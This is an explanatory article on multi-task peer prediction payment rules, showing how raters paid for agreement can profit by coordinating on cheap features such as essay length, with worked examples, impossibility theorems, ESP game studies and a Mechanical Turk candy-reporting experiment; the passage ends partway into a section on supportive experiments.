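# When raters paid for agreement report cheap features: a failure of multi-task peer prediction

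## How multi-task peer prediction pays raters, and what it assumes they can see

Peer prediction is a family of rules for paying raters, who may be people or models, for judgements that nobody checks. The rules set each rater's payment, which can be money, points or part of a course grade, by comparing the rater's reports with other raters' reports rather than with correct answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005, in a version that required the designer to know in advance how raters' judgements correlate. Multi-task peer prediction, which dates from 2013, relaxes that requirement. It uses reports on many similar items to estimate how often two raters would agree by chance, and pays only for agreement beyond that. The method's main weakness is that raters can agree about the wrong thing. For example, two students who grade essays by length will agree often without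 having judged the essays' quality.

### Why anyone pays for agreement

Some online courses enrol hundreds of thousands of students, far more than the staff can grade, so the students grade one another. Companies that need images labelled or abusive posts found hire crowds of workers through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) describes a problem common to these cases, which is that the person who pays can see neither how hard a rater worked nor whether the report is correct. A worker who screens images for objectionable content can declare every image clean without opening one, and catching this by checking every image would mean redoing the work. For other questions, such as a survey that asks respondents about their own part in a crime, there may be no way to check the answers.

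One compromise is to check a few reports at random. Dasgupta and Ghosh thought the fraction a designer can afford to check is too small to motivate effort, though they left the formal statement out of their paper. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) later reached nearly the opposite conclusion. If a designer gives up on checking, the only evidence about an item is what other raters reported about it, and paying for agreement is the natural way to use that evidence.

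### Output agreement, and the rater who always writes "good"

Output agreement, the simplest such rule, pays a rater 1 if their report matches that of another randomly chosen rater on the same item, and 0 otherwise. The ESP Game, an image-labelling game from 2004, used this rule.

Suppose two students grade the same essays as "good" or "weak", and each earns 1 for every essay on which they agree. Nine essays in ten are good, and a student who reads carefully judges an essay correctly four times in five, with errors independent of the other student's. If both read carefully and report honestly, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so each earns an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 per essay. If both write "good" on every essay without reading any, they always agree, so each earns 1 per essay and also saves the time reading would take.

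Here, honest reporting isn't a student's best strategy even when the other student is honest. Suppose a student reads an essay carefully and concludes that it is weak. Good essays are so common that this conclusion is probably wrong, and the other student will write "good" with probability about 0.62. To match, the first student should also write "good". As a result, weak essays go unreported, though they are presumably the ones a teacher most wants to hear about.

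Jurca and Faltings showed in 2005 that there is a limit to how much a cleverer rule can help if it still looks at a single task. They studied two raters, one task and two possible answers, with a rule that uses only the raters' answers. If such a rule makes honesty a stable choice, it also allows some pattern of uninformative reporting that pays better.

### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

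Dasgupta and Ghosh's way out was to look at several tasks at once. With one task, a designer cannot tell two careful raters who saw the same thing from two lazy raters who always write "good". With several, the designer can ask whether the raters agree more on the same item than they do on different items. For reports with two possible answers, the payment is

payment = 1[the reports on a shared task match] − 1[the reports on two different tasks match]

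where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The second term pairs the first rater's report on some other task with the second rater's report on a third. Those reports concern unrelated items, so they match only as often as the two raters' general habits make them match. The designer can also average the second term over several such pairs. Raters must not know which of their tasks will serve for the reward and which for the deduction.

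*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended the rule to any number of answers and named it the correlated agreement (CA) mechanism. With two answers and raters whose judgements correlate positively, this rule is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's, so "CA payment" refers to both here. In the paper's small example, the first rater does tasks A and B, and the second does B, C and D. Both answer 1 on the shared task B. The first rater answers 0 on A, and the second answers 0 on C and 1 on D. The first rater's answer on A therefore matches one of the second rater's two answers on C and D, and each rater receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both had answered 1 on every task, both comparisons would have matched, and each would have received 1 − 1 = 0.

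The same arithmetic applies to the two students. A careful student writes "good" on 74% of essays. These are most of the good essays and a few weak ones that the student misjudged.

| What the two students do | Match on the same essay | Match on different essays | Average CA payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read and report honestly | 0.68 | 0.615 | 0.065 |
| Both always write "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
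| Both toss a coin that lands "good" 74% of the time | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0 |
| One reads, the other always writes "good" | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |

Constant reports and coin tosses earn zero on average, because they match another rater's reports as often across different essays as on the same essay. This holds even when the coin has exactly the right bias. The payment on a single essay can still be positive, zero or negative.

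The rule also gives a student who thinks an essay is weak a reason to say so. Over the whole set of tasks, each report counts once towards the reward and once towards the deduction, so its expected value depends on how much more likely it is to match the other student's report on the same essay than on a different one. An unpopular answer seldom matches by chance, so it loses little to the deduction. An honest "weak" matches with probability 0.38 on the same essay and 0.26 on a different one, a gain of about 0.12. A false "good" matches with probabilities 0.62 and 0.74, a loss of the same size.

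The honest pair earns only 0.065 because the essays are unevenly split between good and bad. If half the essays were good, careful students would earn 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. As the items become more alike, the payment for honest work shrinks towards zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh propose multiplying every payment by a constant large enough to cover the cost of effort. This works only if the designer can bound how uneven the split is.

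Mutual information offers a more general explanation of why the subtraction works. It measures how much information one report gives about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. A rater's signal is whatever the rater has learned about the item. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that for two honest raters, the average two-answer payment equals half of one form of mutual information between their signals. Relabelling a signal, blurring it or sometimes replacing it with a coin toss cannot raise its mutual information with a peer's report, so a rater who holds one signal can do no better than to report it unchanged.

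### Grades from one to five

Most grading needs more than two possible answers, which creates a new problem because neighbouring grades are correlated. On a five-point scale, if one student gives an essay a 1, the other is more likely than usual to give it a 1 or a 2. A rule that pays only for exact matches then gives both students a reason to write 1 whenever they think 1 or 2. They match more often, but the teacher can no longer tell which essays they thought deserved a 1 and which a 2.

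Shnayder and colleagues deal with this by first working out which answers go together. For each pair of answers a and b they compute

Δ(a, b) = P(first rater sees a and second sees b) − P(first sees a) × P(second sees b)

A positive Δ means the pair occurs more often than it would by chance. The CA payment treats every pair with a positive Δ as a match and every other pair as a mismatch, both on the shared task and in the deduction. A 1 and a 2 on the same essay now count as a match, so students gain nothing by merging the two grades.

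This complication is common in real grading. The same paper examined 325,523 peer assessments on 104 questions from 17 online courses. The simpler exact-match rule is safe only where seeing one answer makes every other answer less likely for the peer. That held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more.

A designer who does not know which grades tend to occur together can estimate this from the reports. Shnayder and colleagues split the tasks into two halves and score each half using the pattern found in the other, so no report affects the scoring table used for its own half. A reliable estimate requires many tasks, and the number grows with the cube of the number of possible answers.

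### What the guarantees promise

The formal results are about equilibria, situations in which no rater can gain by changing their behaviour alone. In a truthful equilibrium, every rater makes the effort and reports honestly. Most payment rules have several equilibria, and some are useless. For example, if everyone else tosses coins, a rater can't earn a positive CA payment on average whatever they do, so they may as well toss a coin too. Universal coin-tossing is therefore an equilibrium, and no payment rule that relies only on the raters' reports can eliminate every uninformative equilibrium of this kind.

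A designer can hope that the useless equilibria pay badly. An equilibrium is Pareto dominant if it pays every rater at least as much as any other equilibrium. Raters who could choose an equilibrium together would have no reason to prefer another to a Pareto dominant one.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved two results for questions with two answers. First, it is an equilibrium for raters to make an effort and report honestly, provided that each rater who tries is right more than half the time and cannot single out tasks on which the peers are likely to be worse. Second, if raters cannot tell the tasks apart before working on them, no other equilibrium pays anyone more. Raters who all do the work and then report the opposite of what they found do earn the same as honest raters. Dasgupta and Ghosh thought this strategy unnatural and risky, and it seems unlikely that a class of students would settle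 on it.

They added a result about trusted raters, such as teaching assistants, who always report honestly and are right more than half the time. If every rater has some chance, however small, of being compared with a trusted rater, it is no longer an equilibrium for everyone to toss a coin. The payment rule can be applied without knowing which raters are trusted.

Shnayder and colleagues proved a slightly weaker property, called informed truthfulness, for any number of answers. No combination of strategies pays more on average than honest effort by both raters, and any combination in which a rater ignores the signal pays strictly less, an average of zero. Two raters and three tasks are enough if the designer knows which answers are correlated. The property is weaker because a rater can swap two answers without losing anything if both correlate with the same set of peer answers, as "ape"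 and "monkey" might. Kong and Schoenebeck proved a stronger property for a related family of payments, that honesty pays best whatever the other raters do, but their proof assumes an unlimited number of tasks. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule as the first multi-task mechanism and the CA mechanism as its generalisation.

### One signal per item

Several of the assumptions behind all of this are fairly mild: tasks resemble one another, raters see them in random order, and raters care about their reports only for the sake of the payment. The assumption that each rater has access to exactly one signal about each item, the one the designer wants, is easier to overlook and matters most for what follows.

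The assumption is part of how these papers model laziness. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, a rater who makes no effort guesses and is right half the time. Kong and Schoenebeck explicitly assume that a rater who makes no effort receives a useless signal, independent of everyone else's. Lazy raters in these models can give the same answer every time or answer at random, and the CA payment gives them nothing for either.

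Real lazy raters have more options because they can use an essay's visible features. A student can glance at the length, the formatting or the number of grammatical mistakes, as Gao and colleagues point out, and reviewers can judge a restaurant by its decor without eating there. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, add the essay author's name. Shnayder and colleagues had already acknowledged that every model in the literature assumed such signals away. They noted that raters might also base reports on the average number of syllables per word or the colour of an image's top-left pixel.

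An effortful signal is what a rater learns about an item by judging it carefully. A cheap signal is a feature of the item that a rater can observe with little or no effort. Some cheap signals take more effort than others, as checking a few sentences for grammar takes longer than noticing how many pages there are. They also differ in how much they reveal about quality. For simplicity, Gao and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which the cheap signal takes no effort to observe, looks identical to every rater and has no relation to quality. The author's name is a less extreme case, because strong students tend to write strong essays. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of a top student's essay in impeccable prose that contains large conceptual errors. Raters who only glance at it will probably all make the same mistake of marking it highly.

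These raters' reports vary together from essay to essay, unlike those of raters who repeat a fixed answer or answer at random. Processing a signal cannot raise its mutual information with a peer's report, but that does not protect the mechanism here, because a student who counts pages has switched to a different signal rather than processed the original one. Gao and colleagues' theorems address this case.

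## Peer grading: why grading by length can pay more than grading by quality

Suppose the students in a class grade one another's essays as "good" or "weak" and earn the CA payment for each grade. As before, careful readers are right on 80% of essays and make their mistakes independently, but now half of the essays are good. Students can also see an essay's length without effort, and they all see the same length. Half of the essays are long, including 70% of the good ones and 30% of the weak ones. A student who grades by length writes "good" on the long essays and "weak" on the short ones.

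Careful readers and length graders both write "good" on half of the essays. Grades on two different essays therefore match half the time, whoever gave them, and the average CA payment is the rate of matching on the same essay minus 0.5. Two careful readers match with probability 0.68, as before. Two length graders always match. A careful reader and a length grader match with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, provided that length does not influence the reader's mistakes. Before subtracting the cost of reading, a student earns:

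| | Peer reads carefully | Peer grades by length |
|---|---|---|
| Student reads carefully | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Student grades by length | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The deduction for chance agreement takes away everything a student earns by always writing "good". It takes away only half of what two students who grade by length earn from matching, because their grades vary together from essay to essay.

The teacher is worse off when students grade by length. If three careful students grade an essay and the teacher takes the majority grade, that grade is right about 90% of the time, because independent mistakes tend to cancel. If three students grade by length, the majority grade is right 70% of the time, and adding more students who grade by length does not make it more accurate.

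### A better-paid equilibrium, and a weaker reason to read

If every student grades by length, each earns 0.50 and saves the effort of reading. A student who switches to reading while the others still grade by length earns 0.12, so no student gains by changing alone. This is a cheap-signal equilibrium, and it pays every student nearly three times as much as the truthful equilibrium. The earlier guarantees that no equilibrium pays more than honest effort do not apply, because their proofs assume that each student receives only one signal per essay.

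Two graders who both grade by length would earn 0.50 even if long essays were no better than short ones, because they would still agree with each other on every essay.

Length also weakens the incentive to read in a class where everyone else reads carefully. If students had no signals to use without reading, a student who did not read would earn nothing, so reading would be worthwhile as long as the effort cost less than 0.18. But a student who does not read can grade by length and earn 0.12. Reading then adds only 0.06, and a student whose effort costs more than that will stop. In this case, the harm arises because length predicts quality. The first letter of the essay's title presumably does not, so a student who graded by it would earn nothing from careful peers, and reading would again be worth the full 0.18.

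Dasgupta and Ghosh's suggestion of multiplying all the payments solves only part of this. If the teacher multiplies them by ten, reading adds 0.60 in a class of careful readers, which is enough to compensate many more students for their effort. (A teacher who works out the multiplier from the one-signal model will set it at a third of what is needed, because reading adds 0.18 before multiplication in that model, instead of 0.06.) But the length graders' payments also rise, to 5.00 each, while careful readers earn 1.80 minus the cost of their effort.

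### How few length graders it takes

In practice some students will read and others won't. Let q be the share of a student's possible peers who grade by length, and let c be the cost of reading an essay. The student's average earnings per essay are

reading carefully: 0.18(1 − q) + 0.12q − c = 0.18 − 0.06q − c

grading by length: 0.12(1 − q) + 0.50q = 0.12 + 0.38q

Grading by length pays more than grading by quality once q exceeds (0.06 − c) / 0.44. If reading takes no effort (c = 0), this threshold is about 14% of peers, or roughly 27 length graders in a class of 200. If c is 0.03, half of what reading adds among careful readers, the threshold is about 7%, or roughly 14 length graders.

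The case of free effort describes a student who has already read the essay and is deciding what grade to write. Her judgement differs from the grade based on length for 38% of essays. Suppose she finds a long essay weak. Another careful reader will agree with her only about 58% of the time, because the essay's length is some evidence that she is mistaken. A length grader will always write "good". Once length graders make up more than 14% of her peers, a peer is more likely to write "good" than "weak", so she has a reason to write "good" despite her own judgement.

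Suppose reading takes no effort and students gradually switch to whichever way of grading has been paying more. If fewer than 14% of the class grade by length at the start, the class returns to careful reading. If more do, everyone ends up grading by length, and more than 86% of the students would have to start reading again to reverse this. When reading does take effort, larger payments make that effort matter less, but they cannot raise the tipping point above 14%.

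These figures depend on how well length predicts quality:

| How often length matches quality | What reading adds when all peers read | Tipping point if reading is free | Tipping point if reading costs 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | 26% | 22% |
| 60% | 0.12 | 21% | 16% |
| 70% | 0.06 | 14% | 7% |
| 80% | 0 | 0% | Reading never pays |

When length predicts quality better, grading by length does less damage to the grades, but fewer students have to do it before the others gain by switching too. In the last row, length is as accurate as one careful reader, so no student has a reason to read. The teacher would still like them to read, because the majority of three careful readers is right about 90% of the time, while length is right only 80% of the time.

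### Would another payment rule do better?

The CA payment isn't the only way to reward agreement. Earlier researchers proposed several others, and Gao and colleagues list their formulas. One divides the reward for a match by how common the matching answer is, so that agreeing on a rare answer pays more. Another divides it by the square root of how often two raters both give that answer. For the class in the example, the average payments per essay, leaving out fixed additions and multipliers, are:

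| Payment rule | Two careful readers | Two length graders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a match (output agreement) | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Match divided by how common the answer is | 1.36 | 2.00 |
| Match divided by the square root of how often both raters give the answer | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| CA payment | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Graders who score by length earn more than careful readers under every rule tried, though the margin varies. Testing rules one at a time can't show whether some cleverer rule would pay careful readers more. Gao and colleagues settled that question with a general argument that also covers rules not yet invented.

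The model allows three or more raters. For each item, a rater chooses whether to observe the effortful signal, at a fixed cost, or the cheap one, and then chooses what to report.

The argument applies to payment rules that a designer can run without knowing the distribution of raters' signals, meaning how often each signal occurs and how often different raters' signals agree. Gao and colleagues call these rules universal. They focus on them because real designers seldom know the distribution and because nearly all the rules in the literature are universal. Some universal rules require more than a grade from each rater. Under the robust Bayesian truth serum, for example, each rater also predicts what the others will report. The original method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser is not universal, because the designer must know the distribution to use it.

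Theorem 1 states that for any universal rule there is some environment in which the truthful equilibrium is not Pareto dominant. The proof uses two kinds of signal, A and B. Suppose that under the rule raters can honestly report either kind in equilibrium, and that reporting A pays every rater at least as much as reporting B and pays some rater more. In a class where careful reading gives students B and a quick glance gives them A, the students are better off reporting what they saw at a glance. In another class, careful reading may give A and a glance B, and there the same rule favours careful reading. But the designer doesn't know which class this is and has to use the same rule in both.

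If no such pair of signals exists, the rule never makes one signal better than another for the whole group, so it cannot make careful judgement better than the low-effort signal. The two might still tie, as they would under a rule that paid everyone a fixed sum. Gao and colleagues count a tie as a failure here, although their definition of Pareto dominance allows ties.

Theorem 2 closes this gap by including the cost of effort. If one signal takes effort to observe and the other takes none, then for any universal rule there is an environment in which the truthful equilibrium is Pareto dominated, meaning that another equilibrium is at least as good for every rater and better for some. The proof needs only an effortless signal with exactly the same distribution as the effortful one.

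Suppose half of the essays are tidy and half are untidy, and tidiness has nothing to do with quality. Each student can tell which is which at a glance with 80% accuracy, and students' mistakes are independent. If everyone grades by tidiness, the grades have the same statistical pattern as careful readers' grades: half are "good", and two students match on 68% of essays. A rule that uses only the grades must therefore pay the same on average in both cases. For the CA payment, that average is 0.18. If the effort of careful reading costs each student 0.03, careful readers are left with 0.15, so every student prefers to grade by tidiness.

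A teacher who saw the length graders' perfect agreement might well become suspicious. The students who grade by tidiness would give her no such clue. Collecting more grades would not help her tell whether students were grading by quality or by tidiness, because both would produce the same pattern of grades however many essays they graded.

### Grading by a hash of the title

Grading by a feature everyone can see earns the most when half the essays have it. If a share p of the essays has the feature, two students who grade by it always match on the same essay and match on different essays with probability p² + (1 − p)². Each earns the difference, 2p(1 − p), which is 0.50 for an even split. If nine essays in ten have the feature, each earns 0.18, the same as for careful reading. To earn more than careful readers, students therefore need a visible feature that splits the essays more evenly than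 nine to one.

Gao and colleagues point out that raters who can see a description of the item can always create a feature to agree on by hashing the description. A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns a text into a number. The same text always gives the same number, but the numbers for different texts are spread evenly and bear no relation to the content. Students could agree to write "good" whenever the hash of an essay's title is even, and each would earn 0.50 without telling the teacher anything about the essays. With grades from one to five, they could divide the hash by five and use the remainder to choose the grade, which would raise the payment to 0.80.

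A teacher can remove the most obvious low-effort signals by hiding the author's name, imposing a standard font and holding every essay to the same length. But students still have to see the essay to grade it, and they can get a shared signal by hashing anything they all see. Gao and colleagues assume an evenly spread signal for a later result, which compares how many trusted grades different schemes need. They say that items' names would be a more realistic source of such a signal than a hash.

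A class of several hundred students is unlikely to agree secretly on a hash function. Length is more worrying because students can all grade by it without any agreement. A student who has to guess without reading the essays will probably guess that the longer one is better, and will expect others to guess the same.

### What the journal version changed

In the 2016 paper, the low-effort signal is an extreme case with no relation to quality. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019) published a revised version in *Artificial Intelligence*, as *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth*, and summarised it in an extended abstract with the same title (2020). In the abstract, the low-effort signal is more like essay length. It correlates with quality, though less than careful judgement does, and raters' low-effort signals agree with each other more than their careful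 judgements do. By this description, a rater who reports the low-effort signal can earn something even when peers grade carefully, which was impossible in the 2016 paper's extreme case.

The 2020 abstract also addresses the objection that a large class could never agree on which superficial feature to use. Students who each form a quick impression from several features, such as length, spelling, vocabulary and whether there are references, may reach similar impressions without agreeing on a single feature. This is plausible, but it's an informal remark in a footnote, with no supporting data. If the impressions are only roughly similar, the cheap-signal equilibrium pays less than the 0.50 that length graders earn.

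The definition of a universal rule also became stricter. The rule must now guarantee a truthful equilibrium for any number of tasks as well as any number of raters from three up. Read literally, this would exclude the CA payment, which needs at least one task for the reward and others for the deduction. But the same abstract later treats the CA payment as universal, so "any number of tasks" presumably means any number large enough to compute the payment.

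The abstract has one impossibility theorem, while the 2016 paper had two. If the careful signal takes more effort than the low-effort one, then for any universal rule there is an environment in which the truthful equilibrium is not Pareto dominant. This is weaker than the 2016 paper's Theorem 2, in which every rater preferred the low-effort-signal equilibrium. The difference hardly matters for the CA payment, because the length example fits the newer model and every student in it prefers to grade by length.

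### How far the theorems reach

Both theorems state that each rule has at least one bad environment, but not how common such environments are. Good environments also exist. Suppose the only cheap feature is a vague impression of style that splits the essays evenly. Each student perceives it with only 65% accuracy, and their mistakes are independent. Two students who grade by style match on 54.5% of essays and earn 0.045 each. Careful readers earn 0.18, so careful reading is more profitable as long as it costs less than 0.135. Gao and colleagues describe this as luck, since the truthful equilibrium is the best paid only if careful judgement happens to earn more than every other available signal by enough to cover its cost.

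The danger therefore depends on how consistently raters perceive the feature they report instead of quality. Anything they can count or copy, such as the number of pages, spelling mistakes flagged by software, or the author's name, looks the same to everyone, so reporting it pays close to the maximum if it splits the essays evenly. First impressions of style or clarity are noisier, so reporting them pays less. Written work has plenty of features that raters can count or copy, so the bad environments are hard to dismiss as mathematical curiosities.

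The theorems also don't rule out that a designer who knows more could do better, but it matters what she knows. Suppose the teacher has learned from past courses that careful readers agree on 68% of essays, and she distrusts any pair of students who agree more often. Students who grade by length could each change one grade in five at random, and their grades would then have exactly the pattern she expects. This may not be stable, since each student might gain by leaving out the random changes. It would help her more to know that length is the cheap feature, because she could then check whether the grades contain anything that length doesn't explain.

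A third limit is that the theorems compare payments in different equilibria but don't predict which equilibrium people will reach. Students may never find the best-paid one, or may reject it because they want to grade fairly. The tipping point suggests that a class of careful readers can stay careful even though everyone would earn more if they all switched to grading by length. A substantial group would have to switch at about the same time to change this, unless reading takes so much effort that students stop one by one.

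### Which equilibria survive small disturbances

One way to narrow down the equilibria is to keep only the stable ones, which the group returns to after a small disturbance. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) applies this test to a complication that the essay example leaves out. Real graders form a finer impression of an essay than "good" or "weak" can express, so they have to decide where to draw the line between the two.

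In the main example, each student's impression of an essay equals the essay's quality plus a personal error, both drawn from a standard bell curve. The teacher announces a threshold, and students are supposed to write "good" if their impression is above it. The question is whether they will keep to that threshold.

Output agreement gives students near the threshold a reason to misreport. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and a student's impression is 0.11. The student should write "good", but since the average impression is zero, the other student's is probably a little lower. The probability that it lies above 0.1 is about 0.48, so "weak" is more likely to match. Students near the threshold start to write "weak", which in effect raises it to perhaps 0.13. The same reasoning then applies to students just above 0.13, and the threshold keeps rising until everyone writes "weak" on every essay. A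 threshold below zero drifts down until everyone writes "good". Only a threshold of exactly zero is an informative equilibrium, and any shift away from zero, however small, starts the drift.

The CA payment reverses this. The deduction makes a rare answer more attractive, so students near the threshold switch to it and the threshold moves towards the middle. With a threshold of 1, for instance, only 24% of impressions are above the threshold. A student whose impression is exactly 1 thinks there is a 0.34 probability that the other student's is higher, so writing "good" earns about 0.10 on average and writing "weak" loses the same amount. Any student with an impression above about 0.27 does better to write "good". From any finite starting point, the threshold moves back to zero and stays there. "Always good" and "always weak" are still equilibria, but they are unstable.

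The drawback of this stability is that the teacher no longer decides what "good" means. Students will end up calling half of the essays good whatever standard she announces. Frongillo and colleagues found the same inflexibility under two other well-known rules and, in simulations, when students have more than two grades. When students' impressions followed a bell curve, no rule they tested gave the teacher more than one stable, informative set of thresholds. Distributions with three or more well-separated peaks gave her some choice.

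They propose asking for more grade levels than the teacher needs and merging them afterwards. If students choose among four grades, neighbouring grades count as matches, and personal errors vary as much as quality does, the thresholds between grades settle at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The teacher can then split the four grades into "good" and "weak" at any of these thresholds, passing roughly 70%, 50% or 30% of the essays.

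None of this makes students less likely to grade by length. Every strategy in the model is a threshold on one private impression of the essay. Frongillo and colleagues set aside the possibility of students grading by a shared detail, such as the essay's first word. They acknowledge that this would earn optimal payments under multi-task rules and that it "seems impossible to fully rule out". They also describe an earlier stability analysis by Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, which has a similar gap. It found multi-task rules more robust than output agreement, but its examples of strategies are honest reporting, always reporting "high" and always reporting "low".

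Grading by length easily passes the same test in the essay class. If a few students start to read the essays, grading by length still pays everyone more, so those students have good reason to go back to it. The drift that upsets private thresholds doesn't occur either, because it starts with students near the threshold who are unsure what their peers will write. Students who have all settled on five pages as the cut-off know what the others will write about an essay of five and a half. The CA payment therefore makes blanket answers unstable but not agreement on length. Careful reading is also stable if the effort costs less than 0.06, so we can't tell from theory alone which of the two a real class would settle into. Experiments with human raters have given mixed results.

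## Image labelling and paid experiments: do people coordinate on cheap answers?

The ESP game used output agreement on a large scale years before anyone proposed a multi-task payment. It pairs two strangers online and shows both the same image. Each types words without seeing the other's. Once both have typed the same word, it becomes a label for the image, the pair scores points and the next image appears. A game lasts two and a half minutes and includes up to 15 images. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) reports that 13,630 people produced nearly 1.3 million labels in the game's first four months.

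Players are never told to describe the image, only to think like each other, so everyone could have typed "a" every time. In practice the labels did describe the images, because strangers who cannot talk to each other have little else to match on. Von Ahn and Dabbish showed 20 images, each with its first six labels, to 15 people who had never played. On average they said they would use about 85% of the labels to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and they found fewer than 2% irrelevant.

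Von Ahn and Dabbish still planned for cheating. One idea was to ban a pair from using the same word twice in a session. This would stop players from gaining by always typing "a", much as the CA deduction stops a student from gaining by always writing "good". They also considered players who type "one" for the first image, "two" for the second, and so on. This strategy gets round the ban and would also get round the CA deduction, because the players' labels always match on the same image and never across different images. The proposed defence was to accept a label only after several pairs had agreed on it, since an image rarely comes up in the same position each time. That would keep false labels out of the database, but the players would still earn points for matching.

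### A program that plays without seeing the image

Players can agree on labels that are correct but require little effort. *Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) examined the labels on about 14,500 images from Google's version of the game. More than 10% of the labels were colours. Players also agreed on near-synonyms (81% of the images labelled "guy" also had the label "man") and preferred general words such as "building" to specific ones such as "terraced house". A player who recognises an oak has little reason to type "oak", because the partner is much more likely to type "tree" or "green".

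To see how much of this a player could guess without looking at the image, Robertson and his co-authors wrote a program that played with human partners and used only the "off-limits" words. These are labels that earlier pairs had agreed on, which the game displays beside the image and forbids players to reuse. The program had learned from past games which labels tend to follow which, so given "car" and "suv", it tried "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck". Over 205 games, it matched its human partner on 69% of 1,335 images.

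The program matched on 81% of the 1,105 images that had at least one off-limits word. By subtraction, it matched on only about one in ten of the other 230, where it could only try words that are common across all images. The designers had introduced off-limits words to make the labels more varied, but the list also gives both players a signal that they can read without effort and that differs from image to image.

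This shows that a player who ignored the images could still score, but not that human players did ignore them. The human partners were presumably looking at the images, and the word that matched was usually the second or third they had typed. The paper gives no match rate for two humans, so it's hard to say how much not seeing the image lowered the program's match rate.

Google had already tried to encourage specific labels by awarding 50 to 150 points for a match, depending on the word. The differences were too small to matter much. When the program played for points instead of matches, it chose the same first word 95% of the time. Robertson and colleagues suggested basing the points on how hard it was to predict a word from the off-limits list. "Red" would then earn little if the list contained "sunset" and "sky", and more if it contained "face" and "nose". They also suggested hiding the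 list and giving no points for matching on a word in it, so that players could not use the list to predict each other's labels. They left testing these changes on players to future studies.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, Jain and Parkes (2013) explain why players type common words. In their model, each player first chooses how hard to think. Low effort brings to mind only the most common words that fit the image, while high effort draws on all the words that fit. The player then chooses what order to type them in. If every match earns the same and players want to match quickly, it is an equilibrium for both to choose low effort and type the most common words first. This holds for any word frequencies, unless all the words are equally common.

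They also show that low effort is the best reply to a partner who makes high effort and types common words first. In the essay class, by contrast, students had a reason to keep reading if their classmates read and the effort was small enough. If ESP players prefer to match on rare words, typing the rarest word first becomes an equilibrium, and high effort can be part of one too. When word frequencies are like those of English, points that rise by a fixed step with each rarer word are enough for this.

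The order in which real players type fits the first version of the model. Robertson and colleagues used their own model to estimate how predictable each human guess was from the off-limits words. First guesses were the most predictable, and guesses from the fifth onwards were, on average, about an eighth as likely. The ESP game is therefore evidence that people coordinate on cheap features of the item itself, such as its colour or general category, though these features are at least true of the image.

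### Telling a clown which candy you received

Players of a game may not behave like paid raters. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues ran what they describe as the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction payment, with 1,988 workers on Mechanical Turk.

The workers played children on Halloween. In each round, a group visits a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. One type gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70% of the time, and both give out gummy bears otherwise. Each child secretly receives one candy and tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays each child based on all the claims. The tutorial explained that children could claim either candy and that the clown couldn't check. Groups of three or four stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't communicate, but they saw a summary of one another's past claims. Each worker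 received $1 plus their average payment per round.

Four groups of workers played under different peer prediction payments, all of which made honesty an equilibrium. A fifth group received a flat payment.

| Payment condition | Payment per round if all give the same answer | Average payment if all are honest | How games ended | Honest players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, most of all on M&M's | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | 46% all "M&M's", about 5% all honest | 15% throughout |
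| Matching pays the same on either candy | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% all "gummy bears", under 4% all honest | 32% at the start |
| Unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.80 | $0.90 | Under 5% split three to one, none all honest | 20% throughout |
| Unanimity pays very little | $0.15 | $0.50 | Under 2% all "M&M's", none all honest | 16% throughout |
| Flat payment, each worker alone | $0.90 | $0.90 | Does not apply | 67% throughout |

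A player who receives M&M's and reports M&M's may be honest or may report M&M's every time, so the researchers inferred players' strategies with a hidden Markov model, which estimates the unseen strategy behind a series of visible choices. A simpler check, which looked for the point after which all of a player's reports fitted one strategy, gave almost identical results.

In the first condition, the share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. To prevent this, the second condition paid the same for either answer, so that players would have no obvious one to choose. Many groups of strangers still settled on gummy bears without talking. Gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of the candies, and players wrote in the exit survey that they had noticed this and used it.

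The third and fourth conditions removed the reward for unanimity. This stopped most players from coordinating, but it didn't make them honest, and none of the 206 games reached the truthful equilibrium. In the third condition, more than half the players used a strategy close to random. They may not have understood what the complicated payment table rewarded.

Workers on flat pay were far more honest, but they also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so the payment wasn't the only difference. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, also object that honest reporting took almost no effort and that nobody told the players honesty was an equilibrium, although a real surveyor would have every reason to tell them. Gao, Mao and colleagues accept the point about effort and suggest that peer prediction may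 suit tasks in which honest reporting takes much more effort than strategic play. Flat pay would presumably do worse on those tasks, because it gives workers no reason to make the effort.

The experiment is about players coordinating on the same answer for every house. The players' only information about each house was their private candies, so they had no superficial feature, comparable to an essay's length, to report.

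### Experiments in which paying for agreement helped

In their 2016 paper on peer grading, Gao and colleagues called the experimental evidence mixed. They contrasted the candy experiment with three studies in which people reported truthfully.

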